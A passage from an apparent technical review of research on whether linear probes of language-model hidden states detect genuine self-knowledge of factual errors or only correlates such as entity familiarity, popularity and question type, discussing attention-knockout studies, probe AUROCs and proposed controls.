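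When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers (0.875 against 0.788). This is expected because a predictor that knows the right answer can check Llama's answer against it, and Qwen does better on MMLU.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models and told it which model had given each answer. On average, it was 82.9% accurate at predicting their successes, compared with 80.7% for predictors that each trained on one model's record. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 compared with 0.835). In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, still above the 74.5% for predictors trained on one model. Most of the useful information was therefore about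 the question and the answer rather than the model that gave it.

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on the hidden states of open models as they processed a question, in order to choose the best model to answer it. The states of Qwen3.5-122B predicted whether Claude Sonnet 4 would be right with an AUROC of 0.906. For targets with open weights, another model's states could work better than the target's own. The questions came from ten benchmarks, so part of the score may come from recognising which benchmark a question belongs to. A strong external model can therefore beat a self-probe on a full test set whether or not the target has a private signal.

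### Privileged access in other tasks

Self-prediction is one test of whether models have privileged access to their own states. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a strict standard for such access. A model must learn about its states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Their four models failed this standard when asked whether a sentence was written at a high or low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They did no better than guessing, and no better on their own sentences than on other models'. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that an outside model predicted other models' behaviour from their past records better than they did themselves, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. By contrast, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can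 LLMs Introspect?*, cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another possible explanation for this advantage, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's explanations of its decisions helped observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger.

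A self-probe that beats every external probe would meet only part of the strict definition of self-knowledge. It would show that the model's hidden states contain information that is hard to get from outside the model. But a trained classifier extracts that information, and the model itself may be unable to use or report it.

### What a private signal could be

A private signal in this sense may be only entity familiarity. If Gemma's training text included articles about Allan Peiper and Llama's didn't, Gemma would be more likely to know his birthplace. A self-probe that read only Gemma's familiarity with his name would then beat an external probe on the disagreements.

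Another experiment by Ashuach and colleagues suggests that familiarity matters a lot. They reduced each question to "This text discusses" and a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the target model's hidden states for this text to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' performance above chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA, but fell to chance on GSM1K. The reduced text usually omits what the question asks about the person or thing it names, so these probes can't have been detecting whether the model could recall one particular fact.

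That experiment used only the target's own hidden states, so it doesn't separate the target's private familiarity with a person from the person's fame, which any model could represent. It also doesn't show how much of the gap on the disagreements comes from familiarity and how much from fact-level knowledge. To measure that, researchers would need pairs of questions about the same person, one that the target can answer and one that it can't, so that familiarity with the name is the same for both.

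The design provides even less evidence about a truth signal. The probe reads the last token of the question, before the model has made a statement that could be true or false, so it can only predict whether the model's answer will be right. When Gemma says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago and Llama says Honolulu, the question counts as a disagreement. Gemma's self-probe will probably predict a correct answer, because Gemma's hidden states reflect a familiar name and a strong association with a city.

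## Blocking the flow of information from the name or the question

A probe will struggle to tell a wrong birthplace from a right one if the model produces both in the same way. Researchers can study how the model produces an answer by cutting connections inside it during a run. If the answer changes a lot when later tokens can no longer draw on the name "Barack Obama", the model was using something it had stored about that name; if the answer barely changes, the model was mostly relying on the rest of the sentence. Two groups have used this method to study what hallucination probes read, and both start from an earlier account of how models recall facts.

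### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 and GPT-J, keeping only those the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". Cheang and colleagues summarise their account in three steps. In the early layers, the model enriches the name's hidden states with facts about the subject. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model will write its answer. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for.

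The main evidence comes from attention knockout, which sets the attention score between two tokens to −∞. This makes the attention weight zero, so information can't pass directly from one token to the other. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words ("is owned by") lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the question first and then use it to pick a fact from the enriched name.

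The enrichment depends mostly on the MLP blocks. Geva and colleagues listed the 50 words most strongly associated with the name's hidden state and checked how many occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share approached 50% in the later layers. In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

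Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLP blocks. That difference concerns how the model enriches the name, so the later flow of information from the name to the answer may still be similar.

### Sorting errors by their reliance on the name

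Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers. Cheang and colleagues asked whether wrong answers arise in the same way. They turned Wikidata facts about people into prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The facts covered father, mother, spouse and date of birth, so the example of Obama's birthplace is not from their data.

For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the name's tokens and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original probabilities P with the probabilities Q after blocking:

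JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 and "Honolulu" 0.1, and blocking the name leaves both at 0.5. The divergence is 0.15. If the model had given them 0.55 and 0.45 before blocking, the divergence would be 0.002, because the name would have contributed almost nothing.

They used the average divergence for correct answers as the threshold. An error with a higher divergence is an associated hallucination, meaning that the model relied on a stored but misleading association with the person. Any other error is an unassociated hallucination, as when a model gives a random city for someone it has never read about. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated, compared with 14% of Mistral-7B's.

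### What the probes could and couldn't detect

Cheang and colleagues then trained a separate set of probes for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones, and tested them on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the average AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
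| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the best probe caught 87% of unassociated errors while passing 93% of correct answers. On associated errors, it caught 60% and passed 68% of correct answers. Checking whether the model gave the same answer five times had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones. Adding associated errors to the training data lowered the probes' AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

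The hidden states suggest why. All prompts about fathers share the same wording, so their hidden states at the last token start out nearly identical, with an average cosine of about 0.9, and diverge once information about the particular person arrives. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. Less information from the name had reached the last token in the unassociated errors, and a probe can detect that. The model also spread its probability more widely over possible answers when it made these errors.

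Cheang and colleagues argue from these results that hidden states mainly reflect recall. A probe does not flag "Chicago" as a hallucination because the model produced it from a real association with Obama.

A detector that used only the person's fame, measured by page views, came within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors and failed on associated errors in the same way. We would therefore expect the pattern in the table from a probe that reads recall, but also from one that reads fame. The hidden-state measurements favour recall, since they show the name contributing less to the last token, but they don't show that the probes use this difference rather than some other sign of an obscure name.

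### Errors about famous people

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by page views. LLaMA correctly answered 5% of the questions about the least-viewed group and 52% of those about the most-viewed. From the least-viewed group to the most-viewed, unassociated errors fell from 94% of answers to 34%, while associated errors rose from 1% to 14%.

A user who asks mostly about famous people would therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be hard to detect. Associated errors made up 29% of all errors (14 out of 48) among the most-viewed people, compared with 1% among the least-viewed. If the best AUROCs from the table held within each group, the AUROC for all errors would fall from about 0.93 for the least-viewed people to 0.86 for the most-viewed. Most errors would still be detectable among the most-viewed people, so the problem is serious but smaller than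 the 0.69 suggests.

### Training the model to refuse

The same team tried to teach the models to decline questions they would get wrong. They trained LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The trained model refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind. When they trained it to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones.

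The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. With 200 questions of each kind, these rates are indistinguishable. The model had learned to refuse when it had little stored about a person, and it treated misleading associations like correct memories.

This is probably the best evidence for the "recall, not truth" interpretation, because it doesn't depend on the design of a particular probe. Refusal training could have used any signal that the model's own layers can compute. However, the training was only one pass over the data with small adapter matrices, so the model might not have learned to use a weak truth signal.

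### How much the sorting rule builds in

The most serious objection is that the rule for sorting the errors partly guarantees the result. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those in which the name strongly affects the answer, then reported a strong effect of the name in those errors.

If half of the correct answers have a divergence above the average and half below, a detector that uses only the divergence, and treats a small one as a sign of error, would reach an AUROC of 0.75 on unassociated errors and 0.25 on associated ones. The rule places every unassociated error below the threshold and every associated one above it, so any detector that follows reliance on the name will show a gap between the two scores. Trained probes, refusal training and page views also show the gap, which the rule does not guarantee.

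Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the strong effect of blocking attention is expected, and respond with two other interventions. They corrupted the hidden states of the name and, separately, those of the last token. Both changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors. They call this independent validation, but corrupting the name isn't fully independent. The name can influence the last token only through attention, so corrupting its hidden states removes much the same information as blocking that attention. The link with page views is more independent, because page views played no part in the sorting.

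The 0.69 is also above chance, so some signal separates associated errors from correct answers. It could be a weak truth signal, or it could come from the sorting rule. The probes for associated errors were trained separately, so they could learn the opposite pattern, that a very large effect of the name indicates error. In the calculation above, that pattern alone would give 0.75. But the probe that reads attention to the name, which is closest to what the rule measures, reached only 0.58, so the sorting rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

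Two groups of hidden states can also overlap overall and still be separable along some direction. Cheang and colleagues report a silhouette coefficient of 0.40 for unassociated errors against correct answers and 0.00 for associated errors, where values near 1 indicate well-separated clusters and values near 0 indicate overlapping ones. But this measure uses every dimension, and a truth signal could occupy only a few. They also took the last token's hidden state from the final layer only, while other studies have often found truth-related directions in the middle layers.

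The name can also have a large effect without any stored association with the person. "Roman Lewandowicz" would make Polish first names more likely for his father even if the model had never read about Lewandowicz. Such hints rarely seem to push an error over the threshold, since only 1% of answers about the least-viewed people were associated errors.

In the first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) concluded that models encode "only patterns of knowledge recall". In the July 2026 version, Cheang and colleagues softened the claim to say that hidden states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits an AUROC of 0.69 better. Both versions cover short completions by two models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers say that the results may not extend to long or open-ended text.

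### A test that doesn't sort errors by blocking

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by creating the misleading associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with attributes such as a birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on texts about half of them. Each surname had a typical value for an attribute, which a person with that surname received with probability ρ. Otherwise, they received a random value.

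When ρ was 0, some detectors distinguished hallucinations from correct answers well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, all of them got much worse, including a linear probe on the hidden states. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the invented people to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Refusal training also became less effective, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, didn't help.

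The refusal result is harder to interpret than the detection result. If the unseen people follow the same pattern as the others, a guess based on the surname is right about nine times out of ten when ρ is 0.9. A model that answers doesn't know the person but is usually correct. Wang and colleagues count the answer as a failure to refuse, which makes sense if the detector is meant to catch ignorance but less sense if it is meant to catch false answers.

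They also tested two existing models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on SimpleQA. For each question they measured how strongly the model's answer was associated with the subject on Wikipedia:

association = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

If 300 articles mention the subject, 200 mention the answer and 50 mention both, the association is 50/450, or 0.11. The paper sorts the questions into five groups by this number. Every detector, including the linear probe, got steadily worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the strongest group.

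This result avoids the circularity in the sorting rule because Wikipedia counts do not depend on blocking attention. It also resembles a comparison that holds popularity fixed. Within the top group, right and wrong answers are both strongly associated with their subjects, so a detector that relies on association strength has little to distinguish them. But the groups may differ in other ways, such as the kinds of question they contain.

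### Signals from the question and signals from the answer

Cheang and colleagues read the hidden states before the model had written its answer. A probe that reads them afterwards could compare the answer with the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes do this, using 12 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and four question sets. They trained linear probes to predict whether a finished answer was wrong, then blocked the flow of information from the question.

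For a question such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words, "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the probe's. They called the signal question-anchored if this reversed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not. When the signal was question-anchored, blocking the key words moved the probe's probability by tens of percentage points at many layers, while blocking randomly chosen words of the question had much less effect.

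As with the sorting rule above, the definition guarantees some of this difference, so the other two interventions matter more. In one, they took questions the model had answered correctly and swapped in the subject of another question, which makes the old answer wrong. The probe's prediction changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In the other, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's probability changed a lot for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

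The question-anchored signal was dominant for well-established facts, and the answer-anchored signal for rare ones. Answers in the question-anchored group were more accurate and, on PopQA, concerned more popular entities. The split matters for self-knowledge because models make most of their errors on rare facts. If a probe gives the same result after a fresh run on the answer alone, it can't be relying on a trace of the model's failed attempt to recall the fact, so it must be using the answer's text or what the model recognises in it. A long answer may also repeat the subject's name, which would bring back part of the question.

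Part of the link with accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Blocking the question might push the probe's verdict towards "wrong" for nearly every answer. Only verdicts of "right" could then be reversed, so the question-anchored group would consist of answers that the probe had judged right. Those answers would be more accurate and concern more popular subjects. The large average shifts fit this explanation, because reversals in both directions would mostly cancel out. Counting the reversals in each direction would show how much of the link this explains.

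### Using the two signals for detection

Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the unmodified hidden states to predict which kind of signal the probe was using. They call its success "intrinsic awareness", although a probe's verdict might predict the group for the reason just given. They used the classifier's output, a probability π that the signal is question-anchored, to improve detection in two ways.

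The first method trains one probe on each group and combines their scores:

p = π · p(question probe) + (1 − π) · p(answer probe)

The second method rescales the attention from the answer to the question, increasing it when π is high and reducing it when π is low. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

| Question set | Predicting the kind of signal | Ordinary probe | Two probes | Rescaled attention |
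|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The gains appeared in all the reported models. Two ordinary probes combined in the same way did little better than one, and choosing randomly between the specialised probes did worse than a single ordinary probe, so the specialisation seems to matter. Rescaling attention gave the largest gains, but like the LoRA probes on long text, it changes the hidden states, so it doesn't measure only what the unmodified model represents.

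### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two papers' measurements fit together fairly well, although their titles suggest a disagreement, since one paper describes routes to "truthfulness" and the other says that hidden states mainly reflect recall. Cheang and colleagues found little information flowing from the name when a model makes an unassociated error, usually about an obscure person. Luo and colleagues found that probes on answers about obscure subjects barely use the question. The ordinary probe's scores also vary across question sets roughly as Cheang and colleagues would predict. The probe did best on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects and so probably few associated errors, and worst on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The sets differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

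The experiment that replaced the subject shows that some probes' outputs depend on whether the answer fits the question. But the answer might fit only in the sense that the model associates it with the question. If a question about Obama becomes one about a Polish footballer, the answer "Chicago" is both false and unassociated with the new subject. The probe's output would therefore change whether it detects truth or only association.

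Replacing the relation while keeping the subject would separate the two explanations. Obama worked in Chicago but was born in Honolulu, so changing "worked" to "born" makes "Chicago" false but leaves its association with Obama intact. The probe's output should then change if it reads truth but not if it reads only the association. Luo and colleagues report their main replacement results for subjects only, and they don't separate associated from unassociated errors. Their detection gains could therefore come entirely from errors that Cheang and colleagues found easy to detect.

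## Wrong answers about subjects the model knows

A model can know a lot about LeBron James and still get his birthplace wrong. To catch that error, a probe needs a signal that differs between two facts about the same person, or between two answers to the same question. Brzezinka's probes gave erratic results when separating right from wrong descriptions of famous athletes, but other groups report finding such a signal.

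### Several facts about each name

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, used the same kinds of entity as Ferrando and colleagues (players, films, cities and songs) but labelled each fact separately. They wrote prompts such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is" and checked where the model ranked the tokens of the right answer among possible next tokens. They counted a fact as known if more of these tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if fewer were.

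Gemma 2 2B had a mixture of known and forgotten facts for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities. Linear probes on the prompt's last token, which is always "is", predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.90 in both sizes of Gemma 2. The probes reached 0.84 to 0.86 in the Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, but only 0.55 in the smallest, which has 70 million.

The probe could reach these scores without a fact-level signal, by learning which names go with forgotten facts. Tamoyan and colleagues split the data 70/30 into training and test sets and don't report keeping entities or relations separate between them. Each entity has about four facts, so in a random split about 97% of the test facts (1 − 0.3³) would concern an entity that also appears in the training data.

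Even on new entities, a probe could get close to 0.90 by reading only how well the model knows the entity. Suppose half the entities have two known and two forgotten facts, a quarter have only known facts and a quarter only forgotten ones. A probe that reads the share of an entity's facts that the model knows would fail only when both facts in a pair come from mixed entities. This happens in a quarter of the pairs, and there it would be at chance:

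AUROC = 3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 0.875

The mixed entities are therefore the ones that matter, because this probe would score 0.5 if tested only on them. Tamoyan and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

The labels may also depend on the kind of question. There are only about 200 countries, so when a prompt asks for one, the right country could easily rank in the top 500 even if the model learned nothing about the player. The researchers revised their prompts to balance known and forgotten facts across relations, but the labels are still uneven across types of entity. For Gemma 2 2B, 67% of the film facts and 31% of the player facts are labeled as known. A detector that used only the type of entity, which the prompt states, would have an AUROC of 0.67. The paper also lists the same counts of known and forgotten film facts (3,602 and 1,810) for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 12B. This may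 be an error in the table, or the labels may depend less on the model than they should.

A "known" label also doesn't mean the model would answer correctly. If the model ranks Cleveland first and the correct birthplace, Akron, second, the birthplace still counts as known, so the probe learns not to flag a prompt that the model answers incorrectly.

Tamoyan and colleagues also changed the test prompts without retraining the probes. The AUROC fell slightly, to 0.88, when they put the name in quotation marks, and to 0.87 when they added an unrelated sentence. Adding three facts about other entities lowered it to 0.85, and adding three facts about the same entity lowered it to 0.77. They suggest that the extra facts dilute the signal. But three facts about an obscure player could also make the name look familiar to the model, so a probe that detects familiarity should also do worse on this test.

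### What the question asks for

The kind of question affects how a model responds even when it knows nothing about the subject. Lu, Liu and colleagues (*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, 2026) asked four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about invented subjects, such as a building called Tedoso Hall and a star called Bolo-03459. They used 200 questions for each of 15 relations and counted any specific answer as a hallucination, since the models should have declined to answer.

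They then measured how linear each relation is, using real subjects. If s is the hidden state for a landmark and o the one for its country, they looked for one matrix W and one vector b that work for all landmarks:

ô = W · s + b

Linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)] over pairs not used for fitting

The second line measures how much closer the prediction ô is to the right answer than the subject was. The example values were 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

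The models hallucinated more on the more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion. Across the pooled models, it was 0.67 to 0.70 after separate adjustments for the length of the prompt and name, and for five ratings of how much the name looked like that of a real entity. The correlations for individual models are imprecise because each uses only 15 relations, so a value of 0.58 is compatible with anything from about 0.10 to 0.84.

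Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it easy for a model to produce an answer. The map that takes a real landmark to its country will also place an invented landmark somewhere among the countries, and the model gives one as its answer. No such map links a company to its chief executive, so the model is more likely to decline to answer. But linear relations may also have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier. For example, there are only 88 constellations but millions of executives. The researchers' checks suggest that linearity matters beyond this, though they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. They did not intervene on the models, so the evidence is correlational.

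A probe trained on these answers, with refusals counted as correct, could do well by recognising the relation, without using any information about the subject. It would then do badly on real subjects, where the pattern is reversed. Lu and colleagues found that when the models gave an answer about a real subject, they were more accurate on the more linear relations. A probe that learned from invented stars to classify answers to constellation questions as wrong would flag some of the model's most reliable answers about real stars.

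### Errors on questions the model can answer

*HACK* holds a model's knowledge fixed and changes the prompt. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each question six times, taking the most likely answer once and sampling the other five. Each model was right all six times on about two thirds of TriviaQA and a third of Natural Questions. It was wrong all six times on most of the rest, and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on fewer than 6% of the questions.

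They then used other prompts to repeat the questions that had received six right answers. Some told the model to be accurate, some gave it a persona, and some contained typing errors and suggested that a low score was good enough. Others imitated ordinary requests, which human annotators rated as neutral. The models got 4% to 14% of the questions wrong across all the prompts, and 4% to 11% with the ordinary requests alone. When told to be fully correct and factual, Gemma changed its answer for the name of a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which could account for some of the changes.

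To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers steered them towards the hidden states associated with right answers. Steering cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Lack of knowledge also explains few of the errors in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where models got the deciding facts about both scientists wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors.

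The researchers also trained linear classifiers to separate errors on known questions from right answers. Classifiers trained with one type of prompt lost less than 5 percentage points when tested on another. Since the model knew the answer in both groups, the classifiers can't just have detected missing knowledge. They may still have detected weak knowledge, because a model that is right nine times in ten would get all five sampled attempts right 59% of the time. The classifiers also read the last token of the finished answer, so they could have used the answer's wording.

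Public correlates probably don't explain most of these errors. On questions two models both knew, the errors they shared made up only 9% to 16% of the errors either made. If each model had erred independently on 5% to 10% of the questions, the overlap would have been 3% to 5%. So some questions are harder for every model, but most errors are specific to one.

### Confident errors

Many detectors rely on a model's uncertainty, so the researchers also sorted the errors on known questions by how certain the model was. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. Depending on the model, question set and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors were confident. These recurred across prompts more often than other errors. With Mistral and first-token probability as the measure, the overlap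 between prompts was 41% for confident errors and 14% for random samples of the same size.

Chat training seems to make models more confident in their wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

The researchers then compared ways of getting a model to abstain. On confident errors, prompts that asked the model to reflect did worst, methods based on certainty did somewhat better, and probes did best. The certainty methods fail partly because confident errors are defined as the ones that look certain. The probes' result is more informative because they did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general, so they must read something besides certainty. Raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved on the existing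 methods by another 1% to 5%.

### Ranking answers to one question

Comparing answers to the same question is a stricter test, because the subject's fame, the type of question and the model's familiarity with the name are then the same for every answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact in this way:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

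K depends on how one scores the answers. A model has hidden knowledge if scores from its hidden states give a higher K than any score from its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: spouse, author, record label and manufacturer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the right one if it was missing. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, and BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

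| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" when asked if it is right | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe gave a higher average K than the output scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

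This is probably the best evidence for a signal finer than familiarity, but the probe could still be using properties of the answers. In the Volvo example, both right answers share a word with the question, so a rule that preferred such answers would also get all eight pairs right. That rule wouldn't help with spouses or record labels, but others might, such as a preference for well-formed names. The main comparison doesn't include a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer. The probe also learned from labelled examples, whereas the output scores involved no training.

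The practical benefit was small. Always taking the most likely next token answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Gemma had the largest measured gap but gained the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Part of the reason is that no sample was right for 56% of the questions. When at least one was, the probe chose a correct one only slightly more than half the time.

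*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to pick the best of 30 sampled answers and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues built on this work.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) that most of this knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model said "yes" every time, although only half were valid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not seen in training.

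Without a probe, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was positive for valid and invalid conclusions alike, so the model always said "yes". Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over this score was only about 0.01.

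When the models wrote conclusions themselves, surface features of the answers predicted errors better than the hidden states did. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten such features, including length and format, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot.

The threshold problem affects studies that compare a probe's accuracy with the model's own. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for example, reports that a probe for the right option was consistently more accurate than the model, and that a second probe could predict the option the model would choose, often with over 90% accuracy. But if a model favours certain positions in the list of options, a trained probe can correct for that bias without finding any hidden facts.

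The objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how answers to one question rank, which a fixed threshold doesn't change. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and a spatial task, which require working something out, so the results may not carry over to recalling facts.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a small neural network used the hidden states of Llama 2 7B to classify simple statements as true or false. Many of the false statements were made by swapping in a random fact. The network was right about 83% of the time. They then asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time, so that right and wrong answers came from the same questions. Average accuracy fell to between 56% and 59%, depending on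 the layer, and was no better for a second model, OPT-6.7B.

This result does not necessarily contradict the evidence for hidden knowledge, because the two tests measure different things. Servedio and colleagues needed one threshold to work across all questions, while K compares answers only within a question. In the Volvo example, the probe ranks both right answers above the wrong ones but scores them below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag them as errors. A model's knowledge is also least reliable on questions it gets right half the time, and Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on facts that the model answered correctly.

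### Recall before the answer and recognition after it

The evidence for a fact-level signal is better when there is an answer to judge. Similarly, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models could pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list, though they could not produce it unaided. The paper compares this to people who recognise a name they can't recall. A probe that ranks answers may be using the same ability, which would be a form of self-knowledge because it depends on what the model has stored.

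The evidence that probes read self-knowledge is weaker when the probes run before the model answers. Ashuach and colleagues' test, which used only a question's names and nouns, suggests that familiarity with the name and the type of question could produce most of the score that Tamoyan and colleagues report. Kazei's probes on Llama 3.2 3B are the main exception. They predicted correctness much better than the text of the question did.

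A hallucination probe on ordinary text usually reads a finished claim, so it could use the stronger signal. But it has to score that claim alone. If a model writes that LeBron James was born in Cleveland, the probe can't compare the score for Cleveland with the score for Akron, because Akron isn't in the text.

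## Controls that would tell self-knowledge from its correlates

In ordinary text, a probe has only one claim to score, but researchers can create comparisons. They can shuffle the labels, match the names, write a second answer to the same question, or retrain the model while keeping the text the same. Each control rules out some explanations of a probe's score but not others.

### Random labels

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this in probes for grammar. A control task gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Then

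selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

Low selectivity suggests that the probe memorised its training words.

The obvious control for a hallucination probe is to train it on random labels, with one coin flip per entity setting the label for all claims about it. This would have been useful for Tamoyan and colleagues' prompts, since a random split puts nearly every test entity in the training data. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 entries, and a linear classifier can usually fit random labels on up to about twice that many points, or 4,608. The dataset has 3,669 entities. If all prompts about an entity gave nearly the same hidden state, a probe could memorise an arbitrary label for almost every entity and repeat it on the test set. Putting all claims about an entity on the same side of the split prevents this.

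*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a simpler check, in which probes trained on random labels got an AUROC of 0.500. Any sound procedure should give that result, because nothing predicts a random label on new data. The check can expose mistakes such as choosing the best layer on the test data, which raised Brzezinka's chance scores to about 0.65.

A probe that detects only popularity passes both checks. It predicts real errors well but performs at chance on labels assigned by coin flip, so its selectivity is high.

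### Matching on popularity, length and position

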